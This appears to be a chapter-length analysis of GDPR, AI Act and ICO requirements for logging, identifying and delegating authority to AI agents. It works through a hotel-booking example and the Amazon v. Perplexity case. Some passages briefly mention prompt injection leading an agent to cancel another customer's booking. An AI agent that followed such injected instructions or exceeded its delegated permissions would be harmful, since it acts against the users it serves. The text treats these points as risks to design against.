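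The stated reason is still worth keeping as a clue, if the field is labelled as the model's statement. A wrong reason, such as "the user asked for this service" when the user did not, can help an investigator find the fault. Changing one thing and running the task again gives better evidence of a cause. Parkinson and colleagues did this when they added privilege labels to tool descriptions and compared the models' choices. The company could remove the suspicious description from the agent's input and see whether the agent still picks the same translator. It would have to run both versions several times, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. It would also need the exact input, model version and settings from the original trace.

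### Legal reasons to keep records

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. The article doesn't mention logs or prescribe any other form of proof. For an agent with fixed services, contracts and a design document may provide much of the proof. If the agent chooses services while it works, those documents cannot prove what happened in a given case. According to the AEPD, the aims of traceability include providing evidence of which data each step processed, particularly special categories, and controlling processors and sub-processors.

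Article 15 of the GDPR also gives people the right to learn "the recipients or categories of recipient" of their data. A man wanted Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, to name the recipients of his. The company first said only that it passed his data to business customers for marketing, and later listed kinds of customer, such as mail-order firms, charities and political parties. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 12 January 2023 (case C-154/21) that the person asking may choose between names and categories. The controller must disclose the actual recipients unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

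The travel company therefore has to name the translation service if the employee asks, and the general entry in its record of processing activities is not enough. The Court said that naming recipients can be impossible, for example when they are not yet known. A company whose agent chose the service, and which chose not to log the disclosure, has a much weaker case for saying it cannot identify the recipient, since it also has to demonstrate its compliance. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that people cannot always see the data flows between agents and tools, which makes rights like this one harder to exercise.

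The same records show the company whom to inform if the employee has the diet note corrected or erased. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the controller to inform each recipient of the change, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The EU's AI Act has logging rules, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists,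 such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

An agent that books hotels is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, while one that ranks job applicants is. Even for the agent that ranks applicants, the Act's logging rules would not guarantee an answer to an applicant who asks who received their data. Article 12 covers events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and it does not generally require an entry for each recipient. The GDPR applies to both agents now.

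### The ICO's call for evidence

The UK regulator, the ICO, has begun to ask what good records of agents look like. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, covering six themes, with responses accepted until 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the document is not binding. The ICO will use the answers to inform its guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which it will take into account when it enforces the law. On the day of the launch, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

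*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence in the ICO's call. Logging comes up under three of the call's themes.

- On data security, the ICO asked about structured logs that record the agent's identity alongside its actions, and about tamper-evident records.
- On transparency, it asked about summaries after a task and about audit trails from which people can see what an agent did and with whose data.
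- On automated decision-making, it asked how logging helps organisations to comply when a decision has several stages.

Other requests dealt with matters such as who is the controller and who is the processor. Eight of the 30 requests concerned transparency, more than any other topic. The ICO conceded that many of these problems need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy.

The requests suggest what the ICO may later expect, but they are questions and create no duties. They also go beyond what common formats provide. For instance, OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for the agent's identity, but its tool span has no field to record whose data a call contained.

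### Logs as a privacy risk

A record detailed enough to answer the employee's question is itself sensitive data. The translator in the sample record received a sentence without a name. The company's log links that sentence to employee E-4471, so someone with access to both the log and the list of pseudonyms can connect the sentence to a name.

The AEPD warns that logs, which make audits possible and deter abuse, can also become "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use the agent. A year of travel records shows where each employee slept, when they worked, what they ate and which of the agent's requests they refused. A manager could use records kept for security to find out who makes plans late at night or who may be ill. People with authorised access may break confidentiality, and an attacker who gets into the log finds everything in one place. The logs may also contain data about people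 who never used the agent, such as a client whose name appears in the calendar.

The AEPD's guide warns against surveillance, but it also lists control over employees who use the agent, to prevent abuse and bias, among the legitimate aims of traceability. The same log entries can serve both. Which one they serve depends on who may read them, for what reason and for how long, so the company has to settle these points before it turns the log on. For example, if the log's defined purpose is to check who approved a payment to the wrong account, ranking staff by how quickly they respond to the agent is a new purpose that the original does not cover.

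It is still unclear how much data an organisation must store to control its agents. The ICO identifies the amount of personal information needed to deploy and govern agents as a valuable area for research. Until there are better answers, a sensible approach is to record only the fields that help answer at least one of the six questions.

### Minimal logs, separate logs and fixed deletion periods

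The AEPD's advice on shared language models also limits this risk. The model's own log stays minimal, and the content goes into a separate log for each processing activity, so the diet note is in the travel log and the salary letters are in the payroll log. Nobody can then build a profile of an employee from the model's log alone, and someone investigating a hotel booking has no reason to open the salary records.

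If another company hosts the model, the customer cannot configure its logs directly and has to rely on a setting or the contract. The AEPD considers the risk greater in this case because an outside party accumulates the prompts from every activity.

Separate logs make some faults harder to find. If the model's host mixed up two requests and put part of a salary letter into a message to a hotel, neither the travel log nor the payroll log would fully show what happened. The minimal log in the shared component should therefore record each request under a number that also appears in the activity's log. An authorised person with a good reason could then link the logs.

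The AEPD also recommends replacing users' names with pseudonyms, and deleting data after fixed periods that differ by category and component. It does not prescribe the periods. The travel company could adopt these:

| Record | Content | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the shared model | Time, requesting agent, type of request, number | 30 days |
| Texts in the travel log | What the agent sent and received | 60 days after the trip |
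| Call data in the travel log | Recipient, version, time, kind of data, purpose, rule, result | Three years |
| List of pseudonyms | Which number belongs to which employee | Three years |

The texts are the most sensitive part of the records, and they stop being useful first because the company needs them mainly to sort out problems with the trip. The company has to keep the call data longer if it wants to tell people who received their data. It has to keep the list of pseudonyms for as long as the call data, or it could no longer find an employee's entries. Agents that fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would need their logs kept for at least six months, so 30 days might be too short for them.

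Deleting the recipients' names early would be a mistake. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07), a 2009 judgment under the law before the GDPR, the EU Court of Justice considered a Dutch rule under which municipalities kept information about recipients for one year but the underlying data for much longer. The Court held that this did not strike a fair balance, unless keeping the recipient information longer would be an excessive burden.

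The AEPD wants designers to plan from the start for people's rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection wherever an agent's memory, including its logs, holds personal data. Erasure is a problem in a log with a hash chain, because if the company deletes the text of an entry, the hash no longer matches and an auditor cannot tell a lawful deletion from a forgery.

The company can avoid this by keeping the text outside the chain and putting only its hash in the record. The chain then remains valid when the company deletes the text after 60 days. But a short text is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that the note concerned coeliac disease could hash a few likely sentences and see whether one matches. The company should therefore add a long random value to each text before hashing it, store that value with the text and delete both together.

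## Agent identity: on whose behalf a call was made

The sample record of the translation call contains the entry "Travel agent 3.1, for employee E-4471", which is only as reliable as the credentials behind it. A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity or permissions, such as a password or key.

Suppose the agent logs in to the hotel's website with the password of the employee, Eva Lind, and the room is cancelled the night before the trip. The hotel's log shows a cancellation by Eva Lind. The entry would look the same whether she cancelled the room herself, the agent cancelled it after misreading an e-mail, or a second program got hold of her password and used it, so even a complete and accurate log doesn't help anyone decide who was responsible.

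A key that several agents share causes a similar problem. If all the company's agents use one key for the translation company, the translator can tell that a text came from the company, but not which agent sent it or for which employee. The company's runtime may record this, but nobody outside the company can confirm the log.

### Identification, authentication, authorisation and delegation

- Identification is a claim about who someone is, such as "this is travel agent 3.1".
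- Authentication is a check that the claim is true, for example by having the agent sign a message with a secret key that only it holds.
- Authorisation is the decision about what the agent may do.
- Delegation is the grant of part of a person's or organisation's authority to an agent, which acts for them but remains recognisable as a separate party.

Identification, authentication and authorisation can each occur without the others. Web browsers send a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Any program can send any string, so this is identification without authentication. A hotel key card gives authorisation without identification, since it opens the door for whoever holds it. An agent that logs in with Eva Lind's password is authenticated as her instead of as itself. Security engineers call this impersonation, even if she agreed to it.

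A chain of delegation can start with an organization instead of a person. For example, an agent that checks hotel prices every night for the travel department acts for the company. The record should then name the company, and preferably also the employee who set the agent up.

### A delegated credential, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program use an account in another without receiving the password. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules build on it. In this example, the hotel booking server accepts credentials from the travel company's own login service.

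1. The agent's client contacts the booking server. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of the login service it trusts.
2. The client opens the login page in Eva Lind's browser and asks for specific permissions, here to search for rooms and book them but not to cancel bookings. She logs in and agrees. The agent never sees her password.
3. The login service returns a one-time code. The client exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that it can present in place of a password. It also has to prove that it is the program that made the original request, so a thief cannot use the code alone.
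4. The client must name the server for which it wants the token, and the token works only there. It expires after a set time, say an hour.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The booking server checks the issuer, the expiry time, the intended server and the permissions.

The booking server can now record both the person and the program acting for her. She can withdraw her consent without changing her password, although a token already in use may keep working until it expires.

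These rules don't always apply, because authorisation is optional in the protocol. A server on the user's own machine usually reads a key from its settings instead. Even when a token is used, it identifies the client application, in which thousands of agents may run. The hotel may therefore learn the name of the product but not which agent made the booking.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to identify the agent as well as the user. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. South and colleagues also want software to translate permissions from ordinary language into structured rules that people can audit.

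Companies could add this design to their existing login systems because it extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. It only helps if the services the agent calls check the new tokens. If the software mistranslates an instruction such as "book something near the office", the resulting permission will be wrong but still validly signed.

A valid token proves that Eva Lind let the agent book rooms, but not that she wanted this particular room. An agent that has followed a prompt injection presents the same token as one that hasn't, so the runtime still has to check each call.

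### A second agent in the chain

The travel agent might delegate the hotel booking to a booking agent run by an outside travel agency. If the travel agent hands over its own token, the booking agent gets every permission the token grants, and the hotel cannot tell the two agents apart.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, avoids this. The travel agent presents its token to the login service and requests a new one for the booking agent. The new token can name Eva Lind as the person concerned, the booking agent as the current actor and the travel agent as an earlier one. If A₀ is the set of things she may do herself, A₁ what the travel agent may do and A₂ what the booking agent may do, the rule for a safe chain is:

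A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Each party can pass on only permissions it has, and should pass on only those the next task needs. The values below are invented.

| Party | Acts for | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva Lind | Herself | Search, book, change and cancel trips | She leaves the company |
| Travel agent | Eva Lind | Search and book, up to €900 | 17:00 |
| Booking agent | Eva Lind, through the travel agent | Book one room in Lisbon, up to €400 | 09:25 |

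If the booking agent tries to cancel a room, or to book one at 09:40, the hotel's server rejects the request. If the agent books the right room in time, the hotel can record the whole chain.

The standard does not guarantee this result, because it lets the login service decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. OAuth permissions are also often plain labels such as `rooms.book`, so setting a limit of €400 requires a more detailed format that both sides support.

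Now suppose the travel agency uses a single key at the hotel for all its customers. The hotel's log then shows only that the agency booked a room at 09:14. The booking includes the guest's name, but the agent typed it in, so it doesn't prove that the guest authorised anything.

The limits disappear too. The agency's key may allow it to cancel any booking it has made, so a hostile message in one customer's task could lead the agent to cancel another customer's room. The key also keeps working after Eva Lind's token expires at 09:25. If the hotel blocks the key after an incident, it stops the agency's bookings for all its customers.

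The travel company's log ends where its agent handed the task to the agency, and the hotel's log begins with a call made using the agency's key. Only the agency can connect the two logs, and it may be the party at fault.

### Short-lived credentials and inherited privileges

The AEPD lists managing identity, authentication and privileges among its measures for controlling agents by design. These measures include using short-lived credentials and preventing agents from inheriting privileges.

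A short lifetime matters because most OAuth tokens work for anyone who has a copy. If a token ends up in a log or a prompt, a thief has an hour to use it instead of a year. But many systems let a program renew its token without asking the user. An agent that can do this for months effectively has a long-lived credential, however soon each token expires. Asking Eva Lind to approve every renewal would add to the approval requests that people already accept without reading.

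Inheritance is a problem because people often have far more access than one task requires. If Eva Lind manages a department, she may be able to read her staff's salaries. A travel agent that inherits her privileges can read them too, although no trip requires it. The same problem arises when the booking agent inherits all the travel agent's privileges. Inheritance is hardest to avoid with agents that control the user's screen.

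### The identifier in the ICO's call for evidence

According to Rijo, the ICO's 2026 call for evidence also covers six-part agent identifiers and session isolation, which keeps one user's data separate from another's.

In the Lisbon booking, a single name would not be enough to identify the agent. "Travel agent" could refer to a product, to one company's configuration of it, or to the copy that worked on Eva Lind's trip. To investigate the cancelled room, the hotel and the company would need to know the software and its version, the organisation operating it, the particular run, and the person or agent that delegated the task. The run matters because sessions are isolated from one another, and if one agent serves forty employees at once, its name and version are the same for all of them.

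The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, calls for organisations to have evidence about their suppliers' data sources and controls, and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. An agent's description of itself is also a label until someone authenticates it.

### When the user agrees and the service does not

OAuth requires the service's cooperation, because the service decides which tokens to accept. An agent in a web browser can work without that cooperation. It uses a website where the user is already logged in, so its requests reach the website as part of the user's session. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerns an agent of this type.

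In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it objected again afterwards. Perplexity decided not to use a user-agent string that would have identified the agent and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

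Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

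A 2016 decision by the same appeals court was precedent for putting the platform's refusal first. The court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their login details, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day. The case concerned Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had ordered it to stop.

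On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges decided the case on the preliminary question of who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and did not decide whether the user's permission outweighs the platform's refusal.

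The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or a company and treated the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer but never directly with Amazon's, so on this record the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed access without discussing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

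Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling concerned only the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.

The result depends heavily on where the software runs. Power Ventures and Perplexity both acted with their users' permission, although the platform had refused access. If a supplier hosts the travel agent on its own machines, which contact the hotel's website directly, the argument that only the user gained access is much weaker. The Ninth Circuit did not decide what would follow if Perplexity's control of the Assistant meant that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. It also did not address other claims, such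 as claims for damage an agent causes.

The ruling also does not give agents a right to enter websites. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind the user. A company that sends an agent to a website under an employee's account may therefore break a contract without breaking the anti-hacking law. The company should check whether a website permits agents before adding it to its service catalogue.

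### Identifiers as a means of tracking

An agent that gives every service the same identifier is easy to track. Suppose Eva Lind's agent always presents the number A-7731. The translation company receives "One guest needs gluten-free meals", with her name deliberately left out. The hotel receives her name and the same number. If the two compare their records, the translation company learns that the guest is Lind. A pharmacy or clinic that the agent contacts later could add to the profile.

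One option is to give the agent a different identifier for each service. OpenID Connect already allows this for people's accounts, and only the login service can connect the identifiers. This prevents services from matching records by identifier alone, but a time, a network address or an unusual request may still reveal that two records belong to the same agent.

A second reply is that a service doesn't always need to know the person. The hotel needs the guest's name, but the translation company needs to know only that a customer with a contract sent the text. The travel company can keep the link to Eva Lind in its own log. The translation company can't trace the call to her alone, but if there is a complaint, it gives the travel company the request number, and the travel company can look her up.

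The company could also change the agent's number after each trip. A service would then find it harder to recognise an agent that misused it last week, and would have to ask the issuer to block the agent.

These replies are reasonably convincing about services that compare records, but much less so about the issuer, which knows every number and may see which services each person's agent contacts. An employer that runs the login service gains another record of its staff's activity, and if a large platform runs it for many employers, an outside company holds that record.

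Identification also makes an agent easier to exclude. Amazon wanted the user-agent string so that it could block the Assistant, and it had launched its own agentic products in 2025. According to Jones Day, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product. Whatever Amazon's motive, a developer whose agent loses access by identifying itself honestly has a reason to disguise it as an ordinary user.

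## Who is controller and who is processor when the agent picks the service

When an agent sends Eva Lind's diet note to a translation service, the company's legal duties depend on the service's role, so knowing which agent sent the note, and for whom, is not enough to determine them. If the service is a processor, the company needs a contract that limits what the service does with the text. If the service is a controller in its own right, the company needs a legal basis for sharing the text and, because the text concerns health, one of the special exceptions for health data.

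### Who decides purposes and essential means

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, but it can leave some practical details to a processor, such as which hardware or software to use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, says only the controller may decide the "essential means". The law firm Mayer Brown (2020), summarising a draft of the board's guidelines, lists these as which data to process, whose data, for how long and who has access.

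The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) assigns roles by what the parties actually do. A contract can help to identify the controller but does not decide who it is, and a controller need not have access to the data. The travel company is therefore the controller for its agent's bookings even if its staff never look at the logs. Calling itself a processor does not make a supplier one if it uses customers' texts for its own purposes.

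The EDPB states in its *Opinion 22/2024* that choosing the recipients is one of the essential means of processing, which the law reserves for the controller to decide. This causes a difficulty when an agent picks a translator from a registry, because the agent is then making the controller's choice.

Picking the service does not make the agent a controller. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* describes the controller as the natural or legal person who determines purposes and means, and software is not a person of either kind. Among regulators, the AEPD classes agents as means of processing, like any other system an organisation might choose, and the ICO says that AI agency does not mean "the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*,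 the AEPD distinguishes execution from responsibility, so operations the agent carries out remain attributable to the organisation that deploys it.

The controller is usually the organisation rather than the employee who handles the data. Article 29 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows people who act under a controller's authority to process data only on its instructions. If a clerk picks a translator as part of the job, the choice normally counts as the employer's, and the same goes for a choice made by its agent. A company that lets its agent search a registry has in effect decided that any service listed there may receive the data, a decision it would have trouble defending.

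### The AEPD's cases

If an agent runs entirely on the organisation's own machines and calls no outside services, the organisation has no other parties to classify. For other cases, the AEPD describes the ways an outside service can be involved and the role that results from each.

- **No personal data.** The service has no role if it cannot link the request to a user.
- **Stored context.** If the service does link such a request to a user, for example to remember earlier ones, it is a processor.
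- **Personal data for the task.** The agent sends a text with someone's name in it to be stored, translated or analysed. The service is a processor.
- **Data supplied to the agent.** The agent looks someone up in a register that a public authority keeps. The authority and the organisation are separate controllers, and one is passing data to the other. Whether the agent may consult the register is a separate question.
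- **Data for the recipient's own purposes.** A clinic's agent reports the cost of a treatment to the patient's insurer. The insurer is a controller, just as it would be if a clerk had sent the bill.
- **The whole agent.** Another company runs the agent as a service and handles the data of the organisation's staff or customers. That company is a processor, like a travel agency that the employer has hired.

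The law firm Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* states the results more cautiously. A service that processes personal data to provide an agent's functions will "typically" be a processor, and reading from an outside register "may" be an exchange between controllers. The caution makes sense because the list sorts services by what they do with the data, and a customer often knows this only from what the supplier says.

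One company can also hold both roles. A translation company is a processor when it translates a customer's text and a controller when it uses the same text to improve its software. The organisation then has to assess each use separately.

### The services in the travel example

The table applies these cases to the Lisbon booking. The roles are likely ones, since each depends on the service's actual conduct and terms.

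| Service | What it receives | Likely role | What would change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and exchange rates | A city, a currency | None | A history linked to the employee: processor |
| Tool registry | A search for Portuguese translators | None | The agent puts the employee's name in the search: processor |
| Outside calendar host | Meetings and the diet note | Processor | Use for its own products: also controller |
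| Model's host | The goal, the calendar entry, messages | Processor | Training its own models on them: also controller |
| Supplier that runs the agent | Everything the agent handles | Processor | The company runs the software itself and the supplier sees nothing: none |
| Airline | Name and flight | Controller | Hardly anything |
| Hotel | Name, dates and diet | Controller | Hardly anything |
| Contracted translator | "One guest needs gluten-free meals" | Processor | No possible link to a person: none |
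| Translator found in the registry | Name and diagnosis | Processor for the translation | Terms that allow reuse: also controller |

The airline and the hotel resemble the insurer in the AEPD's example. Each needs the traveller's data to perform its own contract and keep its own accounts, and the travel company cannot tell the hotel how long to keep a guest's invoice. The travel company therefore has to justify disclosing Eva Lind's diet to another controller, unless she tells the hotel herself.

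The registry's operator is probably not a joint controller, although the case is closer than it looks. The registry's ranking may have determined which translator the agent chose, and so where the diagnosis went. But under the EDPB's guidelines, joint controllers must take part in determining both the purposes and the means of processing, and the operator had no part in deciding why the company needed a translation.

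The translator found in the registry is the hardest entry to fill in. Even without a contract, it was a processor to the extent that it translated a text for the company, because roles depend on the facts. But Article 28(3) requires a contract, and nobody signed one with it. The contract must set out, among other things, the purpose and duration of the processing and the type of data. It must also bind the processor to documented instructions, confidentiality, security measures, deletion or return of the data at the end, and audits.

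A service's public terms could in principle serve as this contract, because Article 28(9) accepts electronic form. But they would have to contain all these points, and many consumer services' terms are written for other purposes. Nobody read the terms in the Lisbon booking, so the company cannot tell whether it used a processor without a proper contract or gave an employee's diagnosis to a second controller that may keep it. Disclosure to a second controller would be worse, because the company would then need a justification for the disclosure as well as a contract for the translation.

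### When a supplier uses the data for itself

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the translation company promised only to translate but then uses the diet note to train its software, it is responsible for the training as a controller. It needs its own legal basis for the training and cannot rely on the travel company's.

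The AEPD accepts that reusing data for purposes unrelated to the original controller, such as retraining language models or security, could be legitimate. It still expects the organisation that deploys the agent to monitor this processing.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken a firmer line on training AI models on data that agents or similar tools extract from users' private messages. The commission leads the supervision of many large technology companies for the whole EU because they have their European base in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, followed several weeks of talks with a number of these companies, several of which had planned such training. The commission told them that this does not comply with the GDPR, and says it has obtained clear commitments that the training will not happen. It has also obtained commitments from several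 companies not to train on special category data such as health data, and its talks on that and other issues continue.

The statement also concerns people who never chose to use an agent. If Eva Lind connects one to her mailbox, it can read what colleagues, friends and hotel staff have written to her. The Data Protection Commission points out that these people are unlikely to know about the agent. The ICO calls processing that people are unaware of "invisible processing" and warns that it can keep them from exercising their rights. The hotel's receptionist is unlikely to ask the model's host for a copy of their data, because they don't know that the host has any.

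The Irish statement covers only training and does not assign roles. Under the EDPB's test, the supplier seems clearly to be the controller for training, since improving a model for all customers is its purpose and not the travel company's. But a promise not to train does not affect the agent's ordinary reading of the mailbox. If the agent reads it to handle the company's business trips, the company remains the controller for that reading.

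### A supplier's agent that engages a new service

Now suppose the travel company buys the agent as a service, so the supplier is a processor. On the morning of the booking, the supplier's agent searches a registry, opens an account with a translation service in the supplier's name and sends it the diet note. The translation service is now a sub-processor, although no one at either company has heard of it.

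The name on the account matters. If the agent had signed up in the travel company's name, the translator would have been the company's own processor, and the company would have been directly responsible for checking it and having a contract with it. The rules on sub-processors apply when one processor brings in another.

Under Article 28(2), a processor may engage another processor only with the controller's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general. According to the EDPB, the controller gives specific authorisation by naming the sub-processor, the activity and the period in writing. If the controller does not answer a request in time, the processor must treat that as a refusal. The supplier's agent sent no request, so its action would breach a contract that requires specific authorisation.

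A general authorisation gives the processor more freedom, because the controller approves a list of sub-processors when it signs and the processor may propose changes later. But the processor has to inform the controller of each intended change, and the EDPB expects it to point the change out actively and leave enough time for an objection. An e-mail the day after the agent calls a new service would be too late, and an automatic message one second before the call would leave no time to object.

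Article 28(4) requires the supplier to bind the translator by contract to the same data protection obligations it has itself. If the translator fails to meet them, the supplier remains fully liable to the travel company. The company can therefore hold the supplier to account, but the authorisation is still missing. According to the EDPB, the controller keeps the ultimate decision to engage a particular sub-processor and the responsibility for it. Who owes Eva Lind damages is a separate question.

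It is less clear whether the supplier has also become a controller under Article 28(10), but the better reading is that it has broken Article 28(2) and remains a processor. Its agent did choose a recipient, and recipients are an essential means, so the supplier is arguably a controller. But Article 28(10) applies to a processor that determines the purposes *and* means, and the purpose here was still the company's business trip. The guidelines likewise describe a processor that starts to determine its own purposes and means. Article 28(2) also forbids unauthorised sub-processors, and that rule would lose much of its point if every breach turned the processor into a controller. If the agent had sent the note to a service that tests translations for the supplier's next product, the purpose would have been the supplier's own, and Article 28(10) would apply.

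### Knowing every sub-processor

In July 2024, the Danish data protection authority asked the EDPB how far down such a chain a controller has to look. The EDPB answered in Opinion 22/2024, adopted that October, that the controller has to look all the way down. However low the risk, the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor "readily available at all times", along with a description of what each one does. According to the EDPB, a controller needs the names to answer people who ask who has their data, to react quickly to a breach, and to reach the next company in the chain if one goes bankrupt or stops replying.

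The processor must supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. In the example, the supplier could do so only if its own runtime recorded the translator's identity, because a network address doesn't provide the required name and contact person.

The controller has to check each company more closely when the risk is higher. It has no general duty to collect every sub-processing contract, but for health data it may have to read the contracts itself or demand more documents from the supplier.

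The law firm HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* quotes an objection from the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies. The alliance called the requirement "unrealistic" for cloud providers and their customers and said it would overburden small businesses in particular, with no real gain in data protection. HSF Kramer adds that some may see the opinion as contrary to the GDPR, which placed obligations on processors as well as controllers.

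The objection is partly valid further down the chain. The supplier's runtime can record the translator it called but not the services behind it, so everyone depends on someone else's list for those names. The objection is much weaker at the first step, because the party whose software makes the call can refuse to make it until it knows who runs the service.

Companies in the EU can use the opinion to see how national authorities are likely to read Article 28 when they inspect a contract. It is not legislation, and it does not bind the UK's regulator.

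### A preapproved list or open discovery

A list agreed in advance can satisfy Article 28(2) even if the agent picks from it while it works. Suppose the supplier's contract has an annex listing three translation companies. The annex gives each company's location, its task and proof of its safeguards, which is the information the EDPB says a controller needs to decide. On the day of the booking, the agent uses whichever company replies first. The agent is choosing only among companies that the travel company has already allowed to receive the text.

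The list in the contract has to match the allowlist in the runtime. If the supplier wants to add a fourth translator, it must notify the travel company, wait for the agreed period and only then add the translator to the allowlist. The supplier breaks this rule if its software updates the allowlist before sending the notice, even if the travel company would have agreed. Like an allowlist, the authorisation can be limited to certain activities.

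Open discovery is much harder to reconcile with the rule. Its defenders could point out that the EDPB wants a general authorisation to include criteria to guide the processor's choice, such as technical safeguards, expertise and reliability. A company could write these criteria in a form software can check. The agent might then use any translator that stores texts in the EU, holds a recognised certificate and offers a contract with all the required clauses. Article 28(5) lets a certificate count as one element of proof.

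But the criteria supplement the notice and the chance to object rather than replacing them. The controller must also still use only processors with sufficient guarantees. Only guarantees that the processor can demonstrate to the controller's satisfaction count, and according to HSF Kramer, the EDPB accepts that written promises alone do not show that a company keeps them.

A more ambitious design would automate the controller's side as well. The supplier's agent would announce the new translator, and the travel company's software would check the translator's documents against the company's written criteria and object or agree within seconds. Article 28(2) sets no minimum period for objecting, so its wording allows a short one. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this. The company would have to show that its criteria were good enough to replace a person's judgement, which would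 be difficult for health data.

Two simpler arrangements keep some of the benefit of discovery. The agent can search the registry and propose a service, which it may use for the next trip once the company has assessed and authorised it. Or the company can permit unassessed services only for texts without personal data. Neither arrangement would have allowed an unassessed service to translate the diet note that morning.

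A company that runs its own agent needs nobody's authorisation to use a processor, but it must still choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and have a contract with each before sending it any data.

### What else a new recipient triggers

The organisation has to update what it tells people. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR let a privacy notice give either recipients or categories of recipients, but the EDPB wants this information to be as specific as possible. Under older guidelines that the board has endorsed, this will generally mean names. An organisation that gives categories should state the type of recipient by its activity, its industry, sector and sub-sector, and its location, so "service providers" is much too vague. The travel company can list three names in its notice to staff if it uses a preapproved list, but with open discovery it could not truthfully give even the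 recipients' location.

Other changes also require a notice, and the AEPD mentions new storage periods and additional automated decisions. The organisation must tell people before it uses data it already has for a new purpose. When a language model run by another company receives personal data, both the agent's users and the people whose data the agent handles must be told.

A new service may require changes to the register of processing activities, including the categories of data and recipients, the transfers abroad, the retention periods and the description of security measures. The AEPD notes that the GDPR sets only a minimum for this register, and advises organisations to connect it to the process catalogue of their quality control system. A change to the agent's tools could then prompt someone to check the register entry.

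Transfers abroad raise the most serious problem because they need their own legal ground. Personal data may leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only under conditions that maintain its level of protection, such as standard contractual clauses. A processor also needs the controller's documented instructions for the transfer, unless EU or national law requires the transfer. If the supplier's agent picks a translator outside the area, the supplier may therefore breach Article 28(3)(a) as well as Article 28(2).

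When one processor sends data abroad to another, the sender prepares the documents: the legal ground, an assessment of the transfer and any extra safeguards. According to the EDPB, the controller must assess these documents and be able to show them to the authority. An agent that has just found a service has no such documents. The destination country may also be unclear, since a service can respond from a computer in Frankfurt and store the texts elsewhere. HSF Kramer reports that the EDPB recognises that onward transfers are hard to trace in practice but does not accept this as an excuse.

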